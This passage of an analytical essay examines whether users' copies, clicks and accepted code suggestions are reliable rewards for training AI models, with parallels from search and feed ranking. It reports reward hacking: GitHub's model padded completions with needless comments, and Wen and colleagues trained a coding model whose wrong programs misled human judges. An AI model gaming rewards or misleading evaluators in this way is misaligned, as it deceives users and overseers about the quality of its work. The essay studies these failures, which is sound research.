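ImplicitRM's equations have the same weakness. Suppose its current estimates of p and t multiply to the true copy rate. For copied responses, the method sets the probability of liking to 1, which contributes pt to the average. For uncopied responses, it uses w, which contributes (1 − pt) × p(1 − t) / (1 − pt), or p(1 − t). The total is pt + p(1 − t) = p, so the estimate of p doesn't change. The same holds for t. For B, the method could settle on p = 0.6 and t = 0.5, on 0.5 and 0.6, or on 0.3 and 1. The two losses are also symmetric, so they don't determine which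 network measures liking and which measures propensity. The outcome depends on the networks' design and starting values.

Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss they would compute if they could see who liked each response. But the proof assumes the correct probabilities for the four groups, which the method computes from its own estimates of p and t. The guarantee therefore holds only if those estimates are correct.

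The separation becomes possible with extra assumptions or extra data. Bekker and Davis assume that propensity depends on only a few known features. For a chatbot, these might be the type of request and whether the response contains a code block. They also need some cases in every category that are certain to be positive. If a developer knew that users liked a set of responses with code blocks, the share of those responses that users copied would give the propensity for code blocks. The same method would work for prose. *Joint empirical risk minimization* instead assumes that both probabilities follow a particular mathematical curve, and acknowledges this as a limitation.

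A more direct solution is to survey a random sample of users about whether they liked a response. If 80% liked A and 8% copied it, its propensity is 0.08 / 0.8 = 0.1. Dividing each copy rate by its propensity then restores the correct order, with A at 0.8 and B at 0.6. This requires explicit feedback, which companies hoped to avoid by using copies, but a modest survey could be enough to correct a very large log. The estimates would be least reliable for answers that people seldom copy, because dividing by a propensity of 0.1 makes any error in the copy rate ten times larger.

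### When users like and copy a wrong answer

Even a perfect correction would recover only what users like. ImplicitRM assumes that every copy signals approval, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation because some clicks are accidental. People also copy text for other reasons, such as checking it elsewhere. In the GPT-4o experiment, about 90% of participants copied something but 46% pasted anything into the answer box, so at least about 44% copied without pasting there.

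Deliberate copies of bad responses are harder to deal with. For example, a programmer who pastes a command that gives everyone access to a folder likes the response because the error message disappears. The method treats every copied response as certainly liked and applies its correction only to uncopied ones, so better propensity estimates would not help here.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 77 people to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip using a GPT-4 chatbot, and planted plausible errors in its responses. They measured how many of the errors ended up in participants' final work. In the trip-planning task, people who relied too heavily on the chatbot often copied and pasted without editing. More careful participants also pasted text but then changed it, so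 a copy log would record both groups as approving.

The study is correlational, and its 15-minute limit may have pushed people to copy text they would otherwise have checked. But if the pattern holds in ordinary use, the least careful users make more copies per person than the most careful ones. A reward model trained on copies would then give extra weight to the judgment of the least careful users, and training with it would adapt the assistant to them.

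People can also like answers more or less without any change in the answers' quality. In the GPT-4o experiment, the same model wrote all the responses, and the researchers delayed the start of each one by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Participants rated the responses more useful after a 9-second wait than after a 2-second one (6.4 against 6.2 out of 7), and more thoughtful after either of the longer waits. The differences are small, but they show that even a perfect measure of liking would include reactions to things other than what the assistant wrote.

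## Whether copied and accepted code is better code

Premise 3 is that when users copy or click, they often cannot judge whether an answer is correct, or do not try to. Programming is the best place to test this, because researchers can run the code to see whether it works, whatever the programmer thought when copying it.

### An experiment with hidden tests

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many short Python tasks as they could. Each participant worked through one of five sets drawn from 17 tasks, which included solving interview-style puzzles, reshaping tables of data and extending existing code. A task counted as complete when the submitted code passed tests the participant could not see.

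Participants had either no assistant or one of seven models. Three models offered autocomplete, which shows a grey suggestion when the programmer pauses and inserts it if they press tab. The other four answered questions in a chat window, with a copy button above each block of code. The models received no description of the task unless the participant typed one in, since real assistants also have to infer what a programmer wants. Participants accepted about 11% of the 5,204 suggestions displayed, and 36% of the 1,055 chat messages led to at least one copy.

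The models are now old. They were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's CodeLlama, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters. Participants without an assistant spent an average of 400 seconds on a task. Three of the models came in both autocomplete and chat versions, and the times below combine the two:

| Model | Time per task, compared with no assistant | Suggestions accepted | Chat messages copied from |
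|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% | 35% |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds less | 5% | 27% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds more | 9% | 29% |

People using CodeLlama-34b took about 18% less time per task than people using CodeLlama-7b, but they accepted fewer suggestions and copied slightly less often. A company choosing between the two by acceptances or copies would have picked CodeLlama-7b, which saved no time.

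The evidence for this reversal is thin, because each group had only about 25 to 35 people. Neither the gap in acceptance (5% against 9%) nor the gap in copying (27% against 29%) was statistically significant. If the four chat models received roughly equal shares of the messages, chance alone would produce a copying gap of four points or more about a third of the time. The evidence for a difference in speed is somewhat stronger, as chat users with the larger CodeLlama were 22.8% faster (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%). The safest reading is that copying rates did not reflect this difference in speed, which is a weaker result than copying rates favouring the worse model. GPT-3.5 also had the highest acceptance and copying rates, and its users saved the most time. No model significantly changed the number of tasks people completed.

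Delay may have been part of the problem. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b took about 10 seconds to respond, twice as long as CodeLlama-7b or GPT-3.5, and one participant found it quicker to work from memory than to wait. The delay did not significantly affect people's performance, but it could have reduced copying regardless of the code's quality.

How often accepted suggestions stayed in the code matched the time savings better than how often programmers accepted suggestions in the first place. The researchers checked whether each accepted suggestion was still there, unaltered, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted, then delete it, so they may accept code before judging it. A minute allows a second look but is rarely long enough to find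 a subtle bug.

The experiment also compares models, whereas a copy reward compares answers. It doesn't show whether the code that people copied from a given model was correct more often than the code they didn't copy. It may well have been, because programmers notice some faults. Of the people who commented on CodeLlama-34b's autocomplete, 54% complained that it lacked context, compared with 32% for the smaller model. They reported suggestions that were unrelated to the code above them or in the wrong programming language. Such faults are easy to see, and rejecting them makes acceptance a better signal, but Premise 3 concerns the errors that people miss.

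Participants also wanted the chat models to "stick to code only" unless someone asked for an explanation. That was sensible because they had a time limit and tests to catch mistakes, and reading an explanation took time and earned nothing. The log counted copies of code, so a reward based on it would also favour code-only answers, even for a programmer who has no tests and needs the explanation to spot a dangerous command. Another participant suggested that the assistant could ask clarifying questions, which would give users nothing to copy.

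### Feeling productive and being productive

In RealHumanEval, the models with higher acceptance rates did get higher helpfulness ratings from participants. On a ten-point scale, CodeLlama-34b got 3.3, CodeLlama-7b 4.2 and GPT-3.5 5.1.

GitHub's researchers had found a similar link two years earlier in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022). They matched survey answers from 2,047 users of Copilot's free preview with logs of their usage. They averaged users' agreement with 12 statements about their work, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", into a score for perceived productivity. Of the usage measures they examined, acceptance rate had the highest correlation with this score, at 0.24. That correlation is reliably above zero but small, accounting for about 6% of the variation between users.

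Persistence correlated less strongly with perceived productivity than acceptance did. The correlation was 0.21 for the share of displayed suggestions that remained unchanged after 30 seconds, and 0.17 for the share unchanged after ten minutes. When the researchers measured persistence as a share of accepted suggestions only, the correlations fell to 0.06 and zero. They suggest that a rough draft that the programmer goes on to edit can be worth more than a perfect but obvious line. Their figures fit this explanation, because the correlation for persistence rose to 0.23, almost as high as for acceptance, when they also counted suggestions with up to a third of the text edited.

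This result seems to contradict RealHumanEval, but the two studies measured different things. RealHumanEval compared several models by how long people took to finish tasks, while Ziegler and colleagues compared users of a single model by how productive they felt. Someone who likes Copilot might accept more suggestions and rate it more highly without getting more done. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that perceived and actual productivity can differ, and cite a small earlier experiment in which programmers liked Copilot but finished no faster.

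In a later trial, developers thought AI had sped up their work when it had slowed it down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 experienced developers to list real tasks from projects they knew well, then randomly allowed or banned AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. Reviewers in these projects hold changes to high standards, so developers could not easily save time by handing in worse code.

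The slowdown in the 2025 trial was never universal, and it is now out of date. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, estimated that AI features made 96 Google engineers about 21% faster on one complex task, though with a wide margin of error. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the 2025 trial, believes that developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026. It could not measure the gain reliably, partly because many developers no longer wanted to take part if they had to work without AI. The developers' mistake about their own speed matters more here than the slowdown. If a company adopts acceptance rate because it matches users' impressions, any errors in those impressions will carry over to the metric.

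### Raising acceptance without improving the code

Ziegler and colleagues warned against treating acceptance rate as the ultimate goal and gave an example of how a tool could inflate it. Suppose the tool cuts every suggestion in half and shows the second half only after the programmer accepts the first. Each accepted suggestion would then count as two acceptances, while each rejected suggestion would still count as one rejection. In their data, programmers accepted about 27 of every 100 suggestions. With the split, they would accept 54 of 127, raising the acceptance rate from 27% to about 43% for exactly the same code.

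GitHub later changed its approach for a related reason. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions* (October 2025), the company built the original Copilot to maximise acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub describes this as a risk and does not report how much shorter suggestions became, but it mentions that developers had complained.

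GitHub now also optimises for accepted-and-retained characters, which measures how much suggested text stays in the code. Its new model raised this figure by 20% and acceptance rate by 12%. The model also had 35% less delay, which could explain part of both gains. GitHub checks correctness before release by running models' code against tests, but it doesn't report how often the code that programmers kept was correct.

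Counting characters removes the incentive to split suggestions but creates one to lengthen them. It also has less support in the 2022 survey, where characters accepted per hour had a correlation of only 0.16 with perceived productivity. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning produced overlong completions with too many comments, which are notes that the computer ignores. GitHub calls this reward hacking, and penalised unnecessary comments in response. It does not identify the reward that caused the problem, so retained characters may not have been responsible. But the episode supports premises 2 and 4, because the model could raise its reward by adding text that did nothing for the program. The risk applies to any company that trains directly on such signals, as Cursor does with accepted suggestions.

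More code does not necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Autocomplete increased lines of code by 228%, but commits (saved sets of changes) by only 36% and releases of finished software by 10%. When developers used autocomplete and two generations of coding agents, commits rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, more new apps appeared, but total use of new apps did not increase.

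The pattern does not show that most of the extra code was bad. Demirer and colleagues attribute it mainly to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases, though they could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. AI may also write the same function at greater length, a possibility Becker and colleagues raise about studies of this kind. Under either explanation, the amount of code developers accept is a poor guide to how much useful software they produce.

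### What predicts acceptance

Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion seems to depend more on the developer and the project than on the suggested code. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested possible predictors of acceptance on about 66,000 logged suggestions from 113 developers at a large technology company. The clearest differences between accepted and rejected suggestions concerned the developers and projects involved. Suggestions were more likely to be accepted when earlier ones had often been accepted by the same developer or in the same project, when the developer triggered suggestions less often, and when the project had less existing code above the cursor. Neither the suggestion's length nor its similarity to the surrounding code made a significant difference.

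The researchers then built a program to predict, before each suggestion appeared, whether the developer would accept it. The program used 12 features, including the developer's past acceptance rate and the editor version, but none described the suggestion itself. It was right 92% of the time on a balanced set of accepted and rejected suggestions.

This strongly supports premise 1, though it doesn't show that programmers ignore quality. The study did not measure correctness, and length and similarity are crude descriptions of code. A project's history may also partly reflect quality, since a model can suit one project better than another. Jiang and colleagues point out that the logs don't show the most important factor, which is whether the code matches what the developer intended.

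Like prompt-level bias, a developer's general readiness to accept suggestions does not change which suggestion would earn the higher reward at a given moment. But a reward model trained on ordinary logs could learn more about the developers than about which code was correct.

The study also gives no sign that programmers simply prefer short suggestions. However, it compared logged suggestions, so it cannot show whether a model trained to maximise acceptance would behave as GitHub feared.

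### Whether programmers check what they take

In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), a survey with follow-up interviews, 89.8% of respondents said they always or often verified code written by AI. More of them relied on reading the code (78.1%) than on automated tests (46.0%). Fewer than half mostly or completely trusted AI code that nobody had modified.

A second survey shows that developers can still miss subtle errors in the code they accept. For *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and watched another 14 at work. Of those surveyed, 99.1% had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, and 93.1% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not afterwards explain. Developers who read more carefully reported accepting fewer bugs.

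The two surveys are compatible, because someone who skims the code and runs it once can honestly claim to have verified it. Both rely on developers' reports about themselves. The 99.1% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because anyone who uses these tools every day will eventually accept a buggy line, and the figure doesn't show how often this happens. The link between careful reading and fewer bugs is more informative, but it is only a correlation, and careful readers may differ in other ways.

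Less experienced users probably check less. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a paper on scientific programming, cites a study in which beginners accepted generated code without validating it. It also cites conflicting findings on how well people check by eye. One study found that looking over a dataset's contents was a successful check, while another found that it made people overconfident in wrong results.

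*How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) describes a pattern of "trust but verify", in which developers treat suggestions as drafts, then test and rework them. This is evidence that programmers stay critical, but it does little to support copying or acceptance as a reward, because much of the checking happens afterwards. A programmer often has to put a function into the project and run it to find out whether it works. The log therefore records the copy before the programmer has judged the code, and the copy stays in the log if the function fails. For these users, premise 3 holds at the moment of copying, even if they check the code carefully later.

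The same issue complicates Anthropic's finding that users question Claude slightly less when it produces code or documents, since some may test the result outside the chat. Anthropic also suggests that a polished result may look as if it needs no questioning, which would directly support premise 3, or that factual precision may matter less for some of these tasks. It also found that users who refined their work over several turns were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who did not. A copy at the end of a long exchange may therefore reflect more scrutiny than a copy of the first answer, but a simple copy reward would treat them the same.

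### When checking misses the error

Some people check and still approve wrong code. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether training could make this more common. It cites Kabir and others' comparison of ChatGPT and Stack Overflow answers to programming questions as evidence that people approve flawed answers when they are wordy. RealHumanEval's participants requested nearly the opposite, which suggests that the most persuasive format depends on whether people are judging an answer or trying to use it.

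Wen and colleagues found that people judging programs wrote roughly two simple tests for each one. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with a reward that imitated this habit. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. Ten students with Python experience judged programs that the model wrote before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it on their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts.

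Training raised the share of programs the students approved by 14.3 percentage points, but barely improved correctness. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, the students approved 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the increase. The trained model's incorrect programs had more tangled logic and fewer of the small, separate functions that make code easy to follow. Some passed every test the students wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests for its problem, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% but failed the first test a student tried.

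A programmer who copies a function, tries it on one or two easy inputs and keeps it if it works would give a model much the same reward. When the researchers trained a model on the full set of tests, its programs were more often correct and its mistakes fooled people far less often. This suggests that the weak tests caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, examines the code behind the paper and finds serious faults that could have exaggerated the experiment's effect. The worst faults are in a separate experiment on answering questions about long stories. The researchers had cut the stories so short that the model usually lacked the information it needed to answer, and they had not given the reward model the stories at all. When the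 critics corrected these faults and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas training had not improved accuracy in the original experiment.

The programming experiment had a milder version of the same problem. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, and the model had to fit each program into 384 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. The critics did not repeat the programming training or the human study, so that result is in doubt but not overturned. They do not dispute the general risk and note that training on user feedback has misled people in real products.

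All of these training experiments used models much weaker than today's. Better models make fewer mistakes, so copied code is more likely to be right. But copying may also become a weaker signal of correctness. Suppose programmers reject every obvious error and copy subtly wrong code as readily as correct code. If an old model gives 30 obviously wrong answers and 10 subtly wrong ones in every 100, a copy reward can discourage three-quarters of its errors. If a new model gives 1 obviously wrong answer and 5 subtly wrong ones, the reward can discourage only a sixth. Differences in how often programmers copy the new model's answers would then come mostly from something other than correctness, such as format or length.

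## What click-based ranking did in search, video and social feeds

Most people who click on a headline or a video can't test it the way programmers can test copied code by running it. Search engines, video sites and social networks have ranked such material by users' behaviour since long before chatbots, so they have already encountered many of the problems that a copy reward would face.

### Position bias in search

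People tend to read search results from the top, so a result can get clicks because it comes first rather than because it is useful. Researchers call this position bias. In *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked searchers' eye movements, compared their clicks with human judgments of relevance, and concluded that clicks are "informative but biased".

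The bias has the same structure as the equation for copies, Y = Y* × T. To click on a result, a user has to notice it and then find it appealing:

P(click) = P(notice) × P(click, having noticed)

Suppose 90% of users notice the first search result and 20% of those click on it, while 30% notice the fifth result and 40% of those click on it. Then 18% of all users click on the first result and 12% click on the fifth. A search engine that ranked results by clicks would leave the less appealing one at the top, where it would continue to get more clicks.

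Joachims and colleagues found that clicks work better as comparisons. A user who passes over the first two results and clicks on the third probably saw all three and preferred the third. Relative preferences drawn from clicks were reasonably accurate on average. Joachims (2007) reports that this was also true of preferences between results from different searches, when users reworded a query.

This remedy is rarely available for chatbots because their logs usually hold only one response per prompt. To get comparisons, a developer would have to show two responses to the same prompt. Position bias matters less in a chat, except when a response lists several links or options.

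### Satisfied without clicking

Someone who searches for the exchange rate between dollars and pounds can read it on the results page and leave. Search engineers call a search without a click an abandoned query, and for years they generally counted it as a failure. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) introduced the term "good abandonment" for cases where the results page gave users what they needed.

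The three Google researchers sampled 3,600 abandoned queries from phones and computers in the United States, Japan and China. They counted a query as abandoned if the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours. They first judged from the query alone whether an ideal results page could have answered it. A weather search passed, but a search for free ringtones failed because the user wants the download itself. The share of queries that definitely or possibly passed ranged from 19% on computers in Japan to 55% on phones in the US.

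Those figures are upper bounds, so the researchers then checked the pages Google had returned. On average, the page clearly or possibly met the need for 56% of the answerable computer queries and 70% of the answerable phone queries. These queries made up roughly 14% of all abandoned searches on computers and 32% on phones, averaged over the three countries.

Li and colleagues relied on their own judgment and didn't ask users. *Leaving So Soon?* (2012) describes a study that did ask users, partly by having searchers give their reasons as they left. Satisfaction was a common reason, and one in five abandonments were unrelated to satisfaction. In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (2016), Williams, Kiselava and colleagues note that most measures of search satisfaction still relied on clicks and time spent on pages, even as search companies tried to answer more questions directly on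 phone screens.

When a search results page shows an exchange rate, people can get what they need without clicking. A reward for clicks alone would favour removing the rate, since people would then have to open a link to find it. Rewarding a chatbot for copies can create a similar problem for candid answers. A student who asks for a proof to be checked and learns that step 3 fails has what they asked for, but the log shows no copy. The reward would therefore favour a polished rewrite of the proof over simply telling the student that step 3 fails.

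Developers could borrow part of Li and colleagues' method by judging from the prompt whether a good answer would contain anything to copy, and ignoring missing copies when it would not. The verdict on step 3 would then no longer count as a failure, but the rewrite would still earn a reward whenever a student copied it. Developers would therefore also have to ignore the copies on such prompts and judge the answers another way.

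### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time to surveys

YouTube originally designed its search and suggestions to increase views. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), it conceded that this had rewarded videos for attracting clicks rather than for holding viewers' interest, and pointed to thumbnails that showed cleavage. *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), also by YouTube, gives the example of a tennis fan who looks for Wimbledon highlights and clicks on one promising thumbnail after another, but finds people in their bedrooms talking about the match.

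In 2012 the company therefore started to rank videos by how long people would watch them. In *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, Covington and Adams (2016) describe a system in which one neural network picks candidate videos and another ranks them. They warn that ranking by clicks tends to favour "deceptive videos that the user does not complete" (quoted in the trade publication Tubefilter, 2017).

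According to a blog summary of the paper, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), the ranking network uses weighted logistic regression. An ordinary classifier would learn whether people click on a video when they see it. The weighted version counts each click in proportion to the time the viewer then spent watching, and counts each showing without a click once. The odds it learns are therefore:

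odds = total time watched / number of showings without a click

The new measure divides total minutes watched by the number of showings without a click. Most showings end without a click, so the result is close to the average time watched per showing. Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. One has a misleading thumbnail and gets 100 clicks, but viewers leave after half a minute. The other contains real highlights and gets 40 clicks, with 10 minutes of viewing each. The misleading video has the higher click-through rate, 10% against 4%. On the new measure, it scores 50/900, or about 0.06, while the highlights video scores 400/960, or about 0.42.

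When YouTube made the change, views immediately fell by 20%, while total watch time rose. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) add in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that retention, meaning how many users keep coming back, rose in the long run. Their paper came out of a workshop where staff from seven large platforms and academics shared their findings.

Ranking by watch time dealt with the problem of videos that people abandon, but it also rewards videos that people finish and regret. In its 2021 account, YouTube mentions staying up late to watch random videos instead of learning a language. In a September 2026 interview reported by the marketing news site PPC Land, YouTube senior director Todd Beaupré described viewers who sit through a video waiting for a payoff that never comes. Clicks also kept much of their importance, because people have to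 open a video to watch it.

A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". YouTube gauges satisfaction partly through surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and it counts the time spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if the rating is four or five. Few viewers respond, so a model predicts how everyone else would have answered. Such predictions can be poor. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, though it said it was sometimes possible to do better.

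The wording of a rating question also affects the answers. Several workshop participants said that people rarely give less than four on a five-point scale. YouTube once offered mostly positive options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", to spread out the answers.

Surveys can identify videos that wasted viewers' time, but they do little to identify false ones. YouTube gives the example of a viewer who is very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, it therefore uses human evaluators who follow published guidelines, and it consults doctors on health. A model learns from the evaluators' ratings and applies them to the whole site. Copied code presents the same problem, because even a perfect measure of what users like would give high scores to code with errors they had not noticed.

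YouTube never stopped using clicks. Its current help page names long-term viewer satisfaction as a goal and still lists clicking among the signs that a video is doing well. Beaupré says that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value". The company has published little data to support its account, but if clicks alone had worked, it would have had commercial reasons to keep relying on them.

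### Whether the most engaging content is worse

Social networks rank posts by predicted engagement, which includes clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent on a post. Several analyses have found low-quality posts among those with the most engagement. BuzzFeed reported in 2016 that half of the highest-engagement Facebook posts about the US election were misinformation. A 2019 internal Facebook analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to fail the company's quality measure.

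Cunningham (2023), the workshop paper's lead author, warns in the essay *Ranking by Engagement* that such correlations can mislead. Suppose appeal and quality are unrelated across all posts, but the ranking system penalises low quality. A poor post then needs more appeal than a good one to reach users. Among the posts people see, the poor ones will therefore be more engaging, even though quality has no effect on engagement. It is unclear whether the 2019 analysis covered all available posts or only those that users saw.

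Cunningham also gives a reason to expect a real conflict. Engagement records an immediate reaction, which is enough to judge a joke but not a factual claim. Honest publishers pick the most engaging true headline, while dishonest publishers can pick any headline, true or false, so the most engaging headlines will be false more often than average.

In his formal version, each headline has an appeal s. A reader who clicks gains s if the headline comes from an honest publisher and nothing otherwise. Dishonest publishers favour appealing headlines until readers' suspicion cancels the advantage. Above some threshold κ, the share of headlines that come from honest publishers is κ/s, so it falls to half at twice the threshold and a third at three times. A click on any headline above the threshold therefore gains the reader κ on average. Readers who are exactly as suspicious as they should be still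 click on all these headlines equally often, including the false ones. Headlines below the threshold are all true and get fewer clicks.

YouTube says it has seen no evidence that borderline content, such as conspiracy theories, is more engaging on average. It says flat-Earth videos, for example, get fewer views than other videos. But a ranking system shows people the most engaging items it can find, and those can be unusually misleading even if the average false video is dull.

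Short tests can miss the harm done by poor content. When YouTube lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within about three months it had risen above the level for users without the change. Facebook removed several quality signals from the ranking for a random group of users. The signals against clickbait and against pages overloaded with adverts had the largest effect. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A company that judged either change by its first few weeks would have chosen the ranking that was worse for its own business.

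### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest published comparison between what users engage with and what they say they want. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed.

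Participants then saw both sets in random order. For each tweet, they reported what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also reported where the tweet fell on the political spectrum, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it affected their view of each side.

The results below compare Twitter's feed with the chronological one. They are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers about the chronological feed varied.

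| Outcome | Difference in Twitter's feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 SD |
| Wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 SD |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 SD |

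The last two rows are the most relevant to copies and clicks. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the site with the engagement-ranked feed. In one long-running experiment, users with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. But when Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted, the algorithm's choices were only slightly better overall, and worse for political tweets, so measuring the improvement by people's behaviour greatly overstated it.

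Unlike correlations between anger and sharing, the study also controls for whom users had chosen to follow. Both feeds reflect those choices, so the choices alone cannot explain the extra anger. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, likewise found that the algorithm amplified emotional and toxic tweets compared with what users had subscribed to.

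Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, keeping the ten that person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's feed, but hostility fell almost entirely because the new feed left out attacks on the reader's own side. People asked what they want may therefore choose to hear less disagreement, which is a bad sign for candour if developers simply reward ratings instead of copies.

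Nobody used this third feed in daily life, and a platform would have far more than 20 tweets to choose from. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. The study still shows that engagement and stated preference can diverge, which is enough to support premise 1.

### The case for engagement ranking, and what improves it

Ranking by engagement helps people find things. In 2008, YouTube's home page would have shown a cooking fan the same popular sports and music videos as everyone else, whereas engagement ranking can show them cooking videos. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms keep some users on chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spend much less time on the site and return less often. When Facebook and Instagram tried near-chronological feeds for three months in 2020, time spent fell by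 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

The chronological feeds also carried more content from untrustworthy sources, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The experiment can't show what ranking by engagement alone would have done, because the normal feeds also used quality signals. It found no significant effect on how hostile users felt towards the other political side, although Milli and colleagues had found small effects immediately after people read each tweet.

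Most platforms now use a mixture like this. At the workshop, five of the seven platforms said they already used surveys about individual items in ranking, and participants broadly agreed that many quality measures increase retention. Platforms have also had success using approval from users who normally disagree. Facebook found that comments that appealed to a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher quality than those that appealed to one side.

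Negative feedback was useful despite its rarity. Facebook users gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When Facebook trained a model on actions such as closing a post and used its predictions in ranking, the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10% and survey ratings of whether posts were worth users' time rose by 3.3%. Thumbs-down ratings of chatbots are similarly scarce and might be just as useful.

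Some changes of this kind may reduce engagement very little. Milli and colleagues cite a recent experiment by Piccardi and others, who lowered the ranking of politically hostile posts on Twitter and found that people liked and shared posts as much as before.

### When people do things they don't want to do

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) questions the assumption, made by companies that rank by behaviour, that what people do reveals what they want. It models users whose choices in the moment conflict with what they actually want, on a platform that wants to serve them but can observe only their engagement.

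A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user opens an app for one video worth 5 points to them. Further videos are worth nothing, and each video, including the first, takes time the user could have spent on something worth 1 point. After each video, the user watches another on impulse with probability p. The average session then lasts 1/(1 − p) videos, so the user's average net benefit is 5 − 1/(1 − p) points.

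With p at 0.5, the user watches 2 videos on average and gains 3 points. If the platform makes the next video harder to resist and p rises to 0.75, the average session doubles to 4 videos and the gain falls to 1 point. At 0.8 the gain is zero. Beyond that, a user who can foresee the loss won't open the app, so engagement rises with p up to 0.8 and then drops to zero. The full model produces the same pattern, as well as long sessions that do the user very little good.

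Engagement can also rise because the service has improved. Suppose p stays at 0.5 but the platform finds a second video that is worth 5 points, so the user always watches both. The average session is now 3 videos and the user gains 7 points. Raising p to two-thirds, with only one good video, would also bring the average to 3 videos, but the user would gain only 2 points. A log of session lengths would look the same in both cases. The paper concludes more generally that whether more engagement makes users happier depends on which features of the content changed to produce it.

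### What carries over to assistants

Users click on a video or headline before seeing the content, often only out of curiosity. They usually copy text after seeing at least part of it, because they mean to use it. A misleading thumbnail therefore can't attract copies the way it attracts clicks. At the workshop, platform staff said that high-intent actions such as bookmarking predicted retention better than casual ones, and a copy is more like a bookmark than a click. On this evidence, copies should be a better signal than clicks. Links inside a chatbot's response can still attract clicks with the same bait used in search.

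Self-control is also a smaller problem for copies, because few people copy spreadsheet formulas on impulse the way they scroll through videos against their better judgment. The theory of inconsistent preferences applies more to rewards for long conversations or daily visits. It may still explain some copies, such as when a programmer copies code to get rid of an error message tonight but would, on reflection, rather have a secure server.

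Cunningham's point about factual claims applies almost as strongly to copies, since users often can't tell whether a response is true. YouTube's experience suggests that switching to a better behavioural signal doesn't solve this problem, since the company still needed people to assess accuracy separately.

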